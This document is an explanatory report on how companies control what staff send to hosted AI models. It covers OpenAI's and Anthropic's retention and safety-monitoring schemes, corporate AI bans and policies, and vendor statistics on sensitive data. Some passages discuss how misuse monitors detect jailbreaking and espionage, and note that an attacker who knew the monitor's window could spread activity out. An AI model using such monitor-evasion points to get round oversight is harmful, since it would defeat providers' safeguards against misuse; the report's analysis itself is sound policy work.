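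The customer has to set up the storage and meet further technical requirements, which OpenAI describes in an implementation guide. Signing up for ZDR used to leave customers with less to manage, but under this arrangement they have to protect a store of their own prompts.

OpenAI's documentation from late November also describes two arrangements, both less generous than the August preview, that apply when OpenAI withdraws ZDR from a customer for a particular model. Under the first, Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, OpenAI keeps the customer's content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages. It may retain flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review, so it can store ordinary code that was never flagged. Staff cannot review the logs unless the law requires it.

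In August, OpenAI promised that customers would control the keys to any content on its own storage, and that its staff would have no copy of those keys. The November description of Private Retention mentions encryption but doesn't specify who controls the keys. Customers should probably get the August promise in writing before they rely on it.

The second arrangement, Safety Retention, does permit human review of content that OpenAI keeps because its classifiers flagged it as a possible violation. OpenAI can impose this arrangement on a customer for specific models if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. For both arrangements, OpenAI lists only three main endpoints as eligible: responses, chat completions and decisions.

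OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies were therefore closer than the August headlines suggested. Anthropic imposed retention on every ZDR customer who wanted certain models, while OpenAI kept the power to impose it on customers one at a time. OpenAI's approach affects fewer customers but is harder to plan around, because a company can't know in advance whether it will be one of them.

### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

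Anthropic's design keeps the monitoring from the June rule but lets customers hold the data themselves. They can store their activity data in their own Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys, access policies and audit logging. Anthropic's automated systems then analyze a rolling window of that traffic for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs that someone is using stolen or leaked credentials.

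When the software flags something, it alerts the customer, whose own staff determine what happened. Anthropic's employees do not need to review it. This addresses the banks' and law firms' objection about who may see their material, but it also means customers need staff to handle the alerts. Large banks already monitor employees for insider threats and may absorb the work easily, but a software company with two security engineers may struggle to do so.

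Customers opt in separately to customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review. A buyer told that a company has Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would need to ask which parts it has switched on. The company could control the keys, for example, and still leave the data with Anthropic. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the cloud company bills the customer for storing, reading, writing and transferring the data. Anthropic also promises that the system will not affect model behaviour, API prices or rate limits.

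Anthropic's announcement does not make clear how long the customer must keep the copy. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reported that the 30-day requirement would remain, but The Stack reported that customers could store the data under their own retention policies. Help Net Security noted that the announcement also omits the length of the rolling window. An attacker who knew that length could spread an operation over a longer period.

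The table compares the June rule with the two later designs, assuming a customer of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards has switched on all three parts.

| | June retention rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | ZDR with Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the content | Anthropic or the cloud company that sells the model | The customer | The customer |
| Who investigates a flag | Approved reviewers at the company that holds the data | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |
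| What the developer's staff receive | Flagged conversations, at least where Anthropic holds the data | No content | The alert's category and severity |

### What customers could use by December

Anthropic had aimed to make Enterprise Frontier Safeguards broadly available in the autumn. On November 23, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. The next day, Anthropic's list of Covered Models still described a future, phased rollout. On November 25, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) described the system as being in public beta. At the start of December, the system was therefore still in beta, and 30-day retention remained the default for anyone who had not arranged otherwise.

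In August, OpenAI was testing its system with early customers and planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. By late November, its documentation cited the paper and the implementation guide, and described ZDR with Private Safety Processing as an existing option for approved API customers. The system does not extend to individual ChatGPT plans. Those plans never had ZDR, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes.

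Anthropic also offers some customers a temporary exemption from its retention rule. Since September, eligible organizations have been able to use Fable under ZDR while they wait for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. By November the exemption covered Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, but not Mythos, and applied only to an organization's internal business applications. Anthropic or the cloud company contacts eligible customers, and others can apply through a form. Some products built on Claude may extend the exemption to their business customers.

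The option has no published end date, but Anthropic may modify or withdraw it. An organization could therefore come to depend on the model and then have to move to customer-held storage or return to the 30-day rule. Anthropic's usage policy and real-time classifiers still apply under the option.

### Does safety monitoring need stored content?

Both companies are right that a system with no memory cannot recognize a pattern over time. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, makes the same point in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), but adds that the security industry has used derived indicators for a generation. These are facts computed from the original material, such as a risk score or a count of failed attempts, and a monitoring system can keep them after deleting the text.

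Indicators might be enough to detect best-of-N jailbreaking, since hundreds of near-misses from one account should produce a conspicuous run of high scores, and Anthropic already keeps its classifiers' results for ZDR customers. In the espionage case, if each step looks harmless, each score will be low and the scores will not reveal the campaign. Investigators who discover a new technique can also search stored text for earlier uses of it. These needs justify keeping some content for some time, but they do not explain why 30 days is the right period, and Anthropic has not argued that it is.

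There is little public evidence that retention has caught anyone misusing the models it covers. In a September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) described cyber operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All of them used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, and Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. The extra safeguards may have worked, attackers may have had little time with the new models, or Anthropic may have missed something. The findings do suggest that the attacks Anthropic caught by looking across requests took place on older models. Those models remain available under zero data retention (ZDR), so the retention rule would not cover similar attacks on them from a stolen account with ZDR.

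Anthropic's temporary option is probably the best argument against its original position. Anthropic let selected customers use Fable for months without 30-day retention, so retention cannot have been essential for every customer. It presumably judged the risk tolerable for known companies working on internal applications, even though stolen credentials, one of its main examples, threaten exactly those companies. The judgment is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it in June.

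Moving the evidence to the customer creates a different weakness. Customers will want to act on an alert if someone has stolen their key, but not if they are the attackers themselves. OpenAI's category-and-severity signal gives the company some basis for closing an attacker's account, although it would have to do so without seeing the evidence. Anthropic's announcement mentions alerts to customers but no equivalent signal to Anthropic. Vetting customers before admitting them would reduce the problem, and seems necessary in any system that depends on their cooperation.

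### Can a provider scan stored text and still call it zero retention?

Under zero data retention (ZDR), the model and the safety classifiers already read the text while handling a request, and the provider then discards it. Automated reading alone therefore does not break a promise of zero retention. The newer designs, however, require a copy to be kept afterwards.

OpenAI uses "zero data retention" (ZDR) to mean that the provider keeps no copy, so a system that stores everything with the customer can qualify. Neither company's monitoring system qualifies if the term means that nobody keeps a copy. *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) emphasizes this distinction and argues that storing the data with the customer does not restore ZDR. Anthropic blurred the distinction by promising "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)",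 as quoted by CX Today.

With customer-held storage, an intruder who gets into the customer's cloud account may find a month of prompts that would not have existed under ordinary ZDR. A court can order the customer to hand them over. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* noted in early September that neither company had said whether someone suing the AI company could also obtain logs held by a customer. But a bank that already records what its employees do may gain little from having no copy. It mainly wants to keep the record away from outsiders, and customer-held storage does that much better than the June rule did.

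ARC Prize might be satisfied too, if its questions left its own storage only for processing. But scanning requires Anthropic's or OpenAI's software to decrypt the stored text, no matter who owns the disk. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic described the monitoring as "done via automated systems we provide to you". That description does not specify where those systems run or what they send back.

Engineers are working on ways to make such software easier to trust. In the USENIX talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali of OpenAI proposed combining encryption with confidential computing, in which special hardware shields data from whoever operates the machine, and remote attestation, in which the machine proves what software it is running. Tetali argued that this could give customers stronger guarantees than a policy alone, but listed appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems.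 Updates are especially difficult for safety monitoring because the provider has to keep changing its detection software as attackers change their methods, and must establish customers' trust in each new version.

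## What company policies allow and how they are made

After reading its provider's terms, an organization still has to tell staff what they may send and to which tools. In 2023 several large companies banned or severely restricted the use of outside models. By 2026 the best known of these companies all allowed strong outside models, mostly through routes they controlled or had under contract.

### The 2023 bans

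On May 1, 2023, Samsung Electronics told staff in a memo to stop using tools such as ChatGPT for work and warned that anyone who broke its security policies could lose their job. The ban followed two incidents reported in the Korean press and relayed by Gordon (2023) in *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*. One employee had uploaded confidential source code to ChatGPT to get help with a faulty database, and another had shared an entire meeting to get minutes. Samsung later called the ban temporary and promised to build its own tools for translation and summaries. Gordon mentions no case of the uploaded code turning up elsewhere, so Samsung imposed the ban as a precaution.

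Amazon had acted earlier and less drastically. In January 2023, one of its lawyers asked employees not to give ChatGPT any confidential information, including code they were working on. According to messages quoted by Gizmodo, the lawyer had already seen output that "closely matches existing material". That output probably did not come from employees' prompts, since ChatGPT was about two months old and public text or coincidence could explain the resemblance.

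*Apple clamps down on employees using ChatGPT* (Gordon, 2023) reported that Apple restricted some workers' use of ChatGPT in May and asked them not to use GitHub's Copilot. By then, JPMorgan and Bank of America had reportedly banned ChatGPT. JPMorgan's data chief, Teresa Heitsenrether, later said the bank did so because it saw its data as an advantage over rivals and did not want the model to learn from it, according to InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan is joining Wall Street’s AI productivity war*.

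These decisions made more sense in early 2023 than they would now. OpenAI could train on ChatGPT conversations, and only in late April did it announce an opt-out and a business subscription that would exclude customers' conversations by default. A manager who wanted staff to use ChatGPT safely had little to buy. The law firm Proskauer also pointed out that companies license some of their confidential information from others. Pasting it into a chatbot could breach the licence, whatever the provider did with it afterwards. (It raised trade secret protection as well.)

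### What the same companies did next

Samsung steered its staff towards an in-house system called Gauss and restricted outside models until 2026. On June 12 of that year, its consumer-products division opened ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude to employees, according to Nam (2026), in *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations*. Digital Today reported that Samsung first tested the three services with 2,500 people and gives access only to employees who complete security training. Samsung still uses Gauss because it connects to the company's internal systems.

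At that point, the chip division had no date for the change. On June 21, OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) announced access for every Samsung Electronics employee in Korea, which should include chip staff there. By August, Samsung's System LSI division was using Claude Code in chip design, according to TechRadar's *Samsung thinks Claude Code can help it boost chip design*.

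Samsung said it made the change for speed and to let staff choose the best tool for the job. It did not argue that the danger it saw in 2023 had gone away. Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Introduces External Generative AI In-House to "Strengthen Global Competitiveness"* lists analysis of market and customer data among the planned uses. Samsung's affiliates were meanwhile recruiting security and governance staff, as 서 (2026) reported in *AI에게 일 맡기는 삼성…15개 계열사 보안 인력 확보전*, and a ban would avoid that cost.

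JPMorganChase released an internal portal called LLM Suite in the summer of 2024 and counted 200,000 users within eight months. Employees use a single interface, while the bank switches between outside models, such as OpenAI's, after vetting each one for security and suitability. In American Banker's *How JPMorganChase democratized employee access to gen AI*, chief analytics officer Derek Waldron said that the bank does not let third parties train on its data, and the article says this includes the prompts employees type. Outside vendors usually charge for each user, but the bank pays only for the computing its platform uses, so idle accounts cost nothing.

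Prompts sent to a hosted model through a portal still leave the bank. The portal's advantage is that employees no longer choose the provider or the account.

In May 2026 JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said at an Anthropic event that he had made a market dashboard with Claude Code in 20 minutes (Fortune, 2026). A month later the bank took Claude off the approved list for its Hong Kong staff. *JPMorgan cuts off Anthropic access for Hong Kong staff* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that attributes the decision to Anthropic's licensing terms. *JPMorganChase blocks Hong Kong staff from using Claude* (Crosman, 2026) notes that Goldman Sachs had made a similar move in April.

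Amazon's decisions are harder to interpret because it also sells AI tools. A later company email, reported by People Matters, still told staff not to use third-party AI for confidential work. Amazon's policy also warned that providers might claim ownership of, or a licence to, what employees generated. In October 2025 Amazon marked OpenAI's Codex "Do Not Use" after an assessment of about six months. In a November memo it recommended its own coding tool, Kiro, and said it did not plan to support additional third-party tools. Reuters reported in *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025) that Kiro relied largely on Anthropic's technology, so distrust of Anthropic's models can hardly have been the main reason for preferring it. The memo mentioned using engineers' feedback to improve Amazon's products.

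Tangermann's *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool* reports that Amazon gave in to its engineers in May 2026 and allowed both Claude Code and Codex. Both run through Bedrock, which is an outside host for other companies but is Amazon's own infrastructure. A list of approved tools is not a reliable guide to what a company thinks is dangerous, because some entries reflect a commercial interest or, as in Hong Kong, a licence.

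Apple seems to have negotiated a right most companies cannot get, to run another company's models on its own servers. Bloomberg's Mark Gurman, quoted in *Claude at Apple* (2026), said that Apple has custom versions of Claude there. MacRumors' *Apple Employees Using 'Enchanté' Internal AI Chatbot to Speed Up Work* (2026) reports that staff have had an internal chatbot called Enchanté since November 2025, which offers Apple's own models alongside Claude and Gemini. eWeek's *Apple Tests Enchanté AI Chatbot for Employee Productivity* quotes Macworld as saying that all the models run locally or on private servers, "with no connection to third parties".

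If so, Apple runs a closed model in-house, which is not among the routes Anthropic documents for ordinary customers. The evidence is journalists' accounts of an internal system. Apple also accidentally left Claude.md files, which hold project instructions for Claude Code, in an update to its Support app. The files suggest that Apple's developers use the tool but don't show where the model runs.

Bank of America has said the least. In 2025 a senior technology executive, Hari Gopalkrishnan, told American Banker that the bank was working with all the main model developers and with open-source models, but would not name companies. American Banker's *Bank of America* also reported that more than 90 percent of employees used Erica, the bank's assistant. But Erica dates from 2018, and the staff version spread during the pandemic, well before ChatGPT, as a way to reset passwords and activate devices.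 The bank's use of GitHub Copilot, which Apple asked its staff to avoid in 2023, is a better sign of change. American Banker's *Bank of America's CTO champions a disciplined approach to AI* reported that the number of the bank's developers using Copilot grew from 500 to 18,500 in under a year.

### How 11 organizations made their rules

Press reports cover very large companies with large legal departments. Khojah and colleagues, most of them at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, studied more ordinary organizations, from firms with a handful of staff to large manufacturers. They interviewed one manager at each of 11 organizations for 30 to 60 minutes, choosing people who could decide or influence whether developers use chatbots. Eight of the managers worked in Sweden and one each in Switzerland, India and the Netherlands. Every organization already used chatbots or had access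 to them, so the study leaves out companies that rejected them entirely. It also leaves out developers' own accounts, since only managers were interviewed.

The researchers sorted the tools into three categories: closed commercial models on free plans, the same kind of model under an enterprise licence, and open-source models on the organization's own servers. The focus of a policy depended on the tool and on whether developers could use it for development work. Some organizations appear in several rows of the table.

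| Situation | Organizations | Main concern of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots barred from development work | 3 | Which tasks are allowed |
| Closed model on a free plan | 4 | Which data staff must not share |
| Closed model under an enterprise licence | 7 | Which chatbot to use, and with what settings and login |
| Open-source model on own servers | 3 | Checking that the output is correct |

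The four organizations on free plans are surprising because providers can often train on what users of those plans type. One was the reading-technology firm whose founder feared chatbots would absorb its algorithms. Without an enterprise contract, such a firm depends on employees to keep sensitive material out of what they type. The founder also said the firm did not have enough lawyers to work through the question.

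Secrecy does not explain every restriction. The three organizations that barred chatbots from software development were two aviation companies and a car company, where faulty code can injure people. One of the aviation companies barred its chatbot from development even though it ran the chatbot on its own servers.

The managers started from what they thought made their company valuable. A team lead at an aviation company said, "Our value is in our source code," and added that the company tried to keep it secret. The eye-tracking company that let Cursor index much of its codebase saw its value in the data it had collected. All 11 managers treated customer data as sensitive. Three relied on ISO 27001, an information-security standard that requires companies to classify their data. One of them described four labels: public, internal, confidential and critical.

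Only three managers described a formal policy document. Most organizations shared the rules by word of mouth, email or company-wide announcement, often as one line such as "do not share confidential information". Managers at smaller companies said this had caused no misunderstandings. Two companies found that developers tend to overlook a document stored on an intranet, so they put the policy in the chatbot for people to read before they get access.

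Companies most often enforced their policies through training. An Indian IT services company repeats its training every six months and adapts it to each role. It also blocks outside chatbots at its firewall. The aviation company with its own chatbot built separate environments for different security clearances, so developers cannot upload documents for analysis, but managers with higher clearance can. This restriction is much stronger than an instruction because it works even if an employee forgets the rule. Some companies didn't let junior engineers use chatbots until they had shown they could do so responsibly.

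None of the 11 policies set out what happens to an employee who breaks the rules. Interviewees explained that the situation had not come up. Samsung's threat of dismissal, by contrast, came after an incident.

### What published policies require

Two published policies illustrate the same elements. Washington State University issued its *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* as a notice in response to GitHub's decision to train on data from personal Copilot plans, starting April 24, 2026, unless users opt out. The *AI Tools Usage Policy* of Voyager Technologies, an American space and defence company, is an undated page that covers five tools.

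Voyager and WSU both name approved tools and restrict personal accounts. Voyager bans personal accounts for company work. For code that it owns or sponsors, WSU approves Copilot only through business or enterprise licences that the university manages. As a narrow exception, someone with a personal plan may use it on institutional code after switching off training and getting written approval. The user could later switch training back on, but the university would at least know from the approval that the account exists.

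The longest part of Voyager's policy covers required settings. Staff must turn off named options in Claude, ChatGPT and Perplexity before using company data, while an administrator manages the settings for Gemini and Google's research tool NotebookLM for everyone. The second method is better because one person can check it. The ChatGPT instruction is a little odd, since a business plan would make it unnecessary. Voyager may be cautious, or some of the accounts it calls "managed" may be closer to individual plans. Turning off training does not change what a provider stores, as xAI's users discovered.

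Voyager's data rule forbids sharing confidential client data, personal information or classified information unless the company has explicitly approved the tool for that class of data. The rule is sensible but incomplete, because the page does not list which tools are approved for which classes, so an employee with a client's file has to ask someone.

A "do not share" rule also assumes that a person chooses what to send. The Samsung employee who pasted in source code did, but when an employee gives a coding agent a one-sentence request, the program selects the files. A company that limits what people may paste therefore also needs a rule about where agents may run. The safest rule is to keep forbidden material off the machine or inaccessible to the agent, because written exclusions can fail, as Copilot's did with the .env file.

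### An illustrative decision table

Suppose a mid-sized European company makes payment software. Its customer contracts list the outside companies that may process customer data. The list includes its cloud supplier but no AI developer. The policy in the table is hypothetical.

| Route | Public code sample | Payments module | Customer database extract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual plan | Yes: anyone can already read it | No: the employer cannot control training or storage | No: no contract covers it |
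| Business plan, default storage | Yes: already public | On approval: no training, but the provider may hold a copy for weeks | No: the provider is not on the customers' list |
| Direct API with zero data retention (ZDR) | Yes: already public | Yes, if developers cannot use features that store data | No: ZDR does not put the provider on the list |
| API through the cloud supplier | Yes: already public | Yes, for models that the supplier runs and that need no retention | On approval: the supplier is on the list, but staff should first remove fields the task does not need |
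| Isolated cloud account | Yes, though a weaker model may do the job worse | Yes: the company administers the machines | On approval, for the same reason as in the row above |
| Open-weight model on own hardware | Yes, with the same drawback | Yes: nothing leaves the company | Yes, for staff who may already open the database |

With the payments module, the company is weighing its own risk and can accept some in return for a better model. The database extract is different because the company has made promises to other people about it, and those promises still apply however good the provider's storage terms are.

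In the extract's fourth row, "through the cloud supplier" is not specific enough, because the approval has to specify the model and the seller. Anthropic, for instance, is the data processor for Claude in Microsoft Foundry, so a company that had approved only Microsoft would be sending customer data to a firm not named in its contracts.

Material can also change class without anyone noticing. A public code sample is harmless by itself, but an agent working on it in the company's main repository may read the files next to it. A payments module whose test folder contains real card transactions counts as a customer database extract in this table, so whoever classifies the module has to check what the folder contains.

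Many companies would also put "no" in the first cell, even though the code is public. If staff never use personal accounts for work, they do not have to judge which files are safe to put in one, and they can use the business plan instead. An eye-tracking company like the one in Sweden might change the second column to allow its code on most routes.

### Bans, tiers and case-by-case approval

A ban is quick to write, easy to understand, and does not require the company to classify its data. It suits a company that does not yet know what a provider does with prompts, as was the case for Samsung in May 2023 and for Microsoft, with one model, in June 2026.

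The usual objection to a ban is that employees will keep using the tools secretly. "They are going to use it anyway," the consultant Aaron McPherson said of bank employees. Brooke Johnson of the software company Ivanti made the same case in *Everyone’s using AI at work. Here’s how companies can keep data safe* (Goldman, 2025). By Ivanti's figures, nearly a third of people who use generative AI at work hide it entirely from management. An employee who hides the tool probably also uses an account that the employer cannot configure, so a ban could push material onto the worst route in the table.

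The objection is plausible, but this evidence for it is weak. Ivanti sells software for managing and securing workplace technology, and its figure covers people who use AI at work generally, not just those whose employers ban it. Some may hide their use because they don't want colleagues to think less of their work, and a permissive policy would not change that. Amazon's engineers complained openly about restrictions on internal forums. One warned that customers would ask why they should trust a tool that Amazon had not approved for its own staff. A ban is most likely to fail when employees have no alternative, so the objection is much weaker when a company bans outside tools but supplies a good one, as the Indian IT company did.

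Under tiered permission, what is allowed depends on the data, the person or the place. Samsung requires training before granting access and, as Herald Business reported, planned detailed rules for different roles. Voyager gives everyone all its tools but has drafted tiers that would restrict Claude Code to engineers. In November, State of AI's *Goldman Sachs Is Pulling Claude Code From Its Bankers and Traders* (2026) reported that new internal guidance at Goldman Sachs reserved coding agents for engineers, although in July the bank's technology chief had praised the tools that traders built with them.

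The case for tiers is that most work is not very sensitive, and a single strict rule would block it along with the sensitive work. But tiers require employees to sort material correctly while in a hurry. Tiers by role avoid this problem but are crude, because an engineer may handle the most valuable code in the company, and a trader may want help with a spreadsheet of public prices.

Case-by-case approval lets a reviewer examine the actual code and contract before deciding. Early in 2026 Amazon required a formal approval process before teams used outside coding tools on production code, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions*, and WSU asks for written approval for personal plans. Review delays work, and no reviewer can clear every call an agent makes, since it may make a dozen to fix one bug. In practice the approval covers a tool or a project, and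 it becomes outdated when the provider changes its terms or the developers add files.

For most companies, the best arrangement is probably tiers for everyday work, individual approval for the few cases near a boundary, and a flat ban only on personal accounts. This works only if the approved tool is good enough that staff prefer it. JPMorgan credits employee demand for part of LLM Suite's growth, and Amazon's retreat suggests that restrictions are hard to maintain when staff prefer another tool.

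### From policy to practice

Some managers interviewed by Khojah and colleagues admitted that, even with clear restrictions, they had limited control over which tools their engineers chose. The car company's manager said, "We don't generate code or use [chatbots] in our code base at all," which is better evidence of the company's rule than of what its developers do. Companies in that group wanted to store employees' prompts in case they needed them later, but did not actively check them against the policy.

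Adoption figures are similarly incomplete. At JPMorgan, 200,000 users had access to a portal, but that figure doesn't show how many pasted in client records or how many also used a personal chatbot on their phones.

Employees can also be stricter than the policy. The password-management company 1Password told its staff to use AI responsibly and stick to approved tools, and listed some unacceptable uses. Its security chief, Jacob DePriest, said the wording made many employees overly cautious. He called this "a good problem to have", but people were avoiding work the company had intended to allow.

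## Surveys and monitoring data on what employees send

Figures on what employees send to hosted AI models come from employee surveys and from software that monitors browsers, networks and work computers. The best-known monitoring figures are published by companies that sell products for controlling this traffic, so they have a reason to make the problem look large. These companies also count such different things that their headline percentages can't be compared directly.

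### Where the 39.7 percent figure comes from

Shadow AI Watch (2026), a website about unapproved AI use, reports that 39.7 percent of the corporate data employees put into AI tools is sensitive, up from 10.7 percent two years earlier. It cites a February 2026 study of seven million workers by Cyberhaven, which sells software that tracks and controls the movement of data. The claim combines two Cyberhaven reports that measured different things.

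Cyberhaven's *AI Adoption and Risk Report* (2025), which covered seven million workers, measured sensitive data as a share of data volume. That share rose from 10.7 percent in 2023 to 27.4 percent in 2024 and 34.8 percent in 2025. Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report* (2026), published in January, covers 2025 and a sample of 222 companies with "hundreds of thousands of employees". It found that 39.7 percent of interactions with AI tools, such as prompts and copy-paste actions, involved sensitive data. The rise may be real, but the 39.7 percent figure does not continue the earlier series because it measures a share of interactions rather than of data volume.

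Cyberhaven's 2026 report counts data as sensitive if the customer's own rules label it so, and leaves out customers who label everything sensitive. The sensitive share can therefore rise because staff become careless, because a company writes more rules, or because it buys a business plan and tells people to use it for confidential work. In the last case, a higher share would mean that the policy was working.

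In a six-month update, Cyberhaven reported that data movements into and out of web-based AI tools grew 80 percent between June 2025 and June 2026, from 21.2 million to 38.1 million. These appear to be totals for all its customers, so new customers may account for part of the growth. Cyberhaven did not update its figure for the share of data that is sensitive.

### One week, counted five ways

An invented example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose 31 of a company's 100 employees use an AI tool in a given week. Thirty of them send 20 harmless one-page prompts each. The other, an engineer, sends 10 prompts, each containing 40 pages of source code that the company labels sensitive. The engineer uses the approved business plan, and the provider discards the text after answering.

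| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive share of the data | 400 of 1,000 pages | 40% |
| Sensitive share of prompts | 10 of 610 | 1.6% |
| Share of AI users who sent sensitive data | 1 of 31 | 3.2% |
| Share of employees who sent sensitive data | 1 of 100 | 1% |
| Cases in which the code reached anyone beyond the provider | None | 0 |

A headline saying that 40 percent of employees leak secrets would be wrong about both the number of people and the leak. If a salesperson also pastes one page containing a customer's password into a personal account, the sensitive share of the data stays at about 40 percent, but the company should probably worry more about that page than about the engineer's 400 pages.

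LayerX's *Enterprise AI and SaaS Data Security Report 2025* (2025) found that 77 percent of employees paste data of some kind into AI tools, and that 22 percent of those employees paste personal or payment-card data. The news article *77% of Employees Share Company Secrets on ChatGPT, Report Warns* (Underhill, 2025) wrongly described the entire 77 percent as sharing sensitive company data.

LayerX's figure of 77 percent for people who pasted data into AI tools cannot be a share of all employees, because the same report found that only 45 percent used AI tools. If LayerX meant 77 percent of AI users, about 35 percent of employees pasted data, and about 8 percent pasted personal or card data.

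### Three vendors, three rates

LayerX sells a browser extension that inspects what people type, paste and upload. Its *State of AI Usage Report 2026* (2026) found sensitive data in 6.48 percent of workplace AI conversations. Netskope sells a service that inspects companies' web and cloud traffic. In July, Netskope (2026) reported that the average organization had 69 "upstream" violations a week, meaning attempts by a person or an agent to send data to an AI service against company policy. The average organization sent 4,731 prompts a week, so it had roughly 1.5 violations per 100 prompts.

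| | Cyberhaven | LayerX | Netskope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 222 customer companies | Customers, number not stated | A subset of customers, number not stated |
| Period | 2025 | Roughly the past year | June 2025 to July 2026 |
| What counts | Data the customer labels sensitive | Personal, financial, and IT and security data | Data sent against the customer's policy |
| Rate | 39.7% of interactions | 6.48% of conversations | About 1.5% of prompts |

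Much of the spread probably comes from differences in definitions. Cyberhaven's rate includes sensitive material that staff send to tools their employer has approved. LayerX has no category for source code, so a conversation containing a proprietary algorithm could count as harmless. Netskope can count a violation only if the customer has written a policy that its software can enforce. Half of the organizations in the 2026 edition of Netskope's *Cloud and Threat Report* had no such data policy for AI tools, and Netskope considers its count an underestimate. Some of the violations it records, however, may be attempts that the software blocked.

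The vendors disagree even about how many people use AI. LayerX found that 18 percent of employees do so in a given week, while Netskope put the figure at 59 percent for the median organization. Netskope's reports are also hard to reconcile. In the earlier one, with data ending in October 2025, Netskope reported that 15 percent of users interact with AI apps each month, but in the later one it reported that 34 percent used them each week in mid-2025. The company may have changed its definition of an AI app or the customers it sampled. Applying any of these percentages to a different workforce would be risky.

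Averages also don't show how unevenly employees use AI. Cyberhaven calculates that the average employee enters sensitive data once every three days. But in LayerX's data, half of AI users had 12 conversations or fewer, while the top 5 percent had at least 144. The typical employee therefore probably sends sensitive data much less often than Cyberhaven's average suggests, and a few employees probably send it far more often.

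Coding agents are harder to measure than chat because a browser extension can't detect an agent that runs in a terminal. According to Netskope, 75 percent of organizations used Claude Code by July 2026, up from less than 1 percent a year before. Cyberhaven, which monitors agents on employees' machines, found that 55.5 percent of developers used a coding assistant in June. At companies with more than 100 Claude Code users, developers launched it an average of 6.45 times a day per machine, but one launch could expose a single file or most of a repository.

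### How much of it is source code

In Cyberhaven's 2025 report, 34.8 percent of all data sent to AI tools was sensitive. Source code made up 18.7 percent of that sensitive data, or about 6.5 percent of all data sent. In the 2026 report, code of every kind made up 8.3 percent of what employees put into AI tools, behind sales material (14.5 percent) and research (10.7 percent). These figures suggest that most of what employees send is not code, though they may not fully reflect what agents read.

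Code appears much more often in policy violations. It accounted for 42 percent of AI data violations in Netskope's report for the year to October 2025. By July 2026 the figure was 35 percent, level with regulated data such as health and financial records (Lagonsin, 2026, *Netskope says downstream AI data breaches are surging*). Passwords and keys made up another 10 percent, and employees typically send those inside code or configuration files.

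The code share fell even though coding agents were spreading quickly, most likely because companies approved the agents, and code sent to an approved tool is not a violation. The number of code violations hardly changed. The two reports imply that an average organization had roughly 94 a month in the first period and 105 in the second. These counts exclude code that companies sent to hosted models with permission, which is probably a far larger amount.

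### Personal accounts

Estimates of personal-account use vary by tool and by the vendor measuring it. In 2025, Cyberhaven found that personal accounts made up 32.3 percent of ChatGPT use, 24.9 percent of Gemini use, 58.2 percent of Claude use and 60.9 percent of Perplexity use. It summarized this as one-third of employees using personal accounts, although the figures are shares of usage, not of employees. LayerX found a similar share for Claude (61 percent of conversations) but almost twice Cyberhaven's share for ChatGPT (62 percent).

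LayerX found that 47 percent of conversations across all tools ran on personal identities. A problem less visible to employers is that 14 percent of the conversations in which people logged in with a work address ran on a personal licence. In total, about 55 percent of conversations took place outside a business plan. An employee who signs up for an individual plan with a work email may believe that the company's terms apply.

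LayerX's claim that providers train on the data in those accounts is too strong, because some of the users may have opted out. LayerX does not report how many did.

Some reports that appear to confirm these figures may not be independent. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* repeats the 47 percent figure, but Akamai, an internet-security company, had just bought LayerX and was using LayerX's data. According to Sentra (2026), a data-security vendor, Verizon's 2026 breach report found that 45 percent of employees regularly use AI on work devices and that 67 percent of those users do so through non-corporate accounts. Both numbers also appear in LayerX's 2025 report. This may be a coincidence, or Verizon may have drawn on the same data.

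### Whether employees admit less than monitoring finds

In the main survey, CybSafe, which sells security-behaviour software, and the non-profit National Cybersecurity Alliance polled 6,500 people in seven countries. ASIS International's *43 Percent of Workers Plug Sensitive Work Information into AI Tools* reports that 43 percent said they share sensitive work information with AI tools without their employer's knowledge. Nearly two-thirds of respondents used AI. If the 43 percent refers only to those users, it amounts to about 28 percent of everyone polled.

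The closest comparison suggests that people admit to more than the software detects. Netskope found that 3 percent of AI users in an average organization violated a data policy in a given month, as did 13 percent in the quarter of organizations with the most violations. Both figures are well below the self-reported 43 percent.

This doesn't prove that employees are unusually frank. The survey appears to cover people's general habits, while Netskope counts one month at a time. Respondents also decided for themselves what was sensitive, and 58 percent of the AI users had received no training on AI's security or privacy risks. Some may have counted a routine email that no company rule would flag, or used a phone or home computer that no employer monitors. To find out whether employees under-report, a researcher would have to survey the people whose traffic the software records and ask about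 the same weeks.

### Whether an approved tool reduces unapproved use

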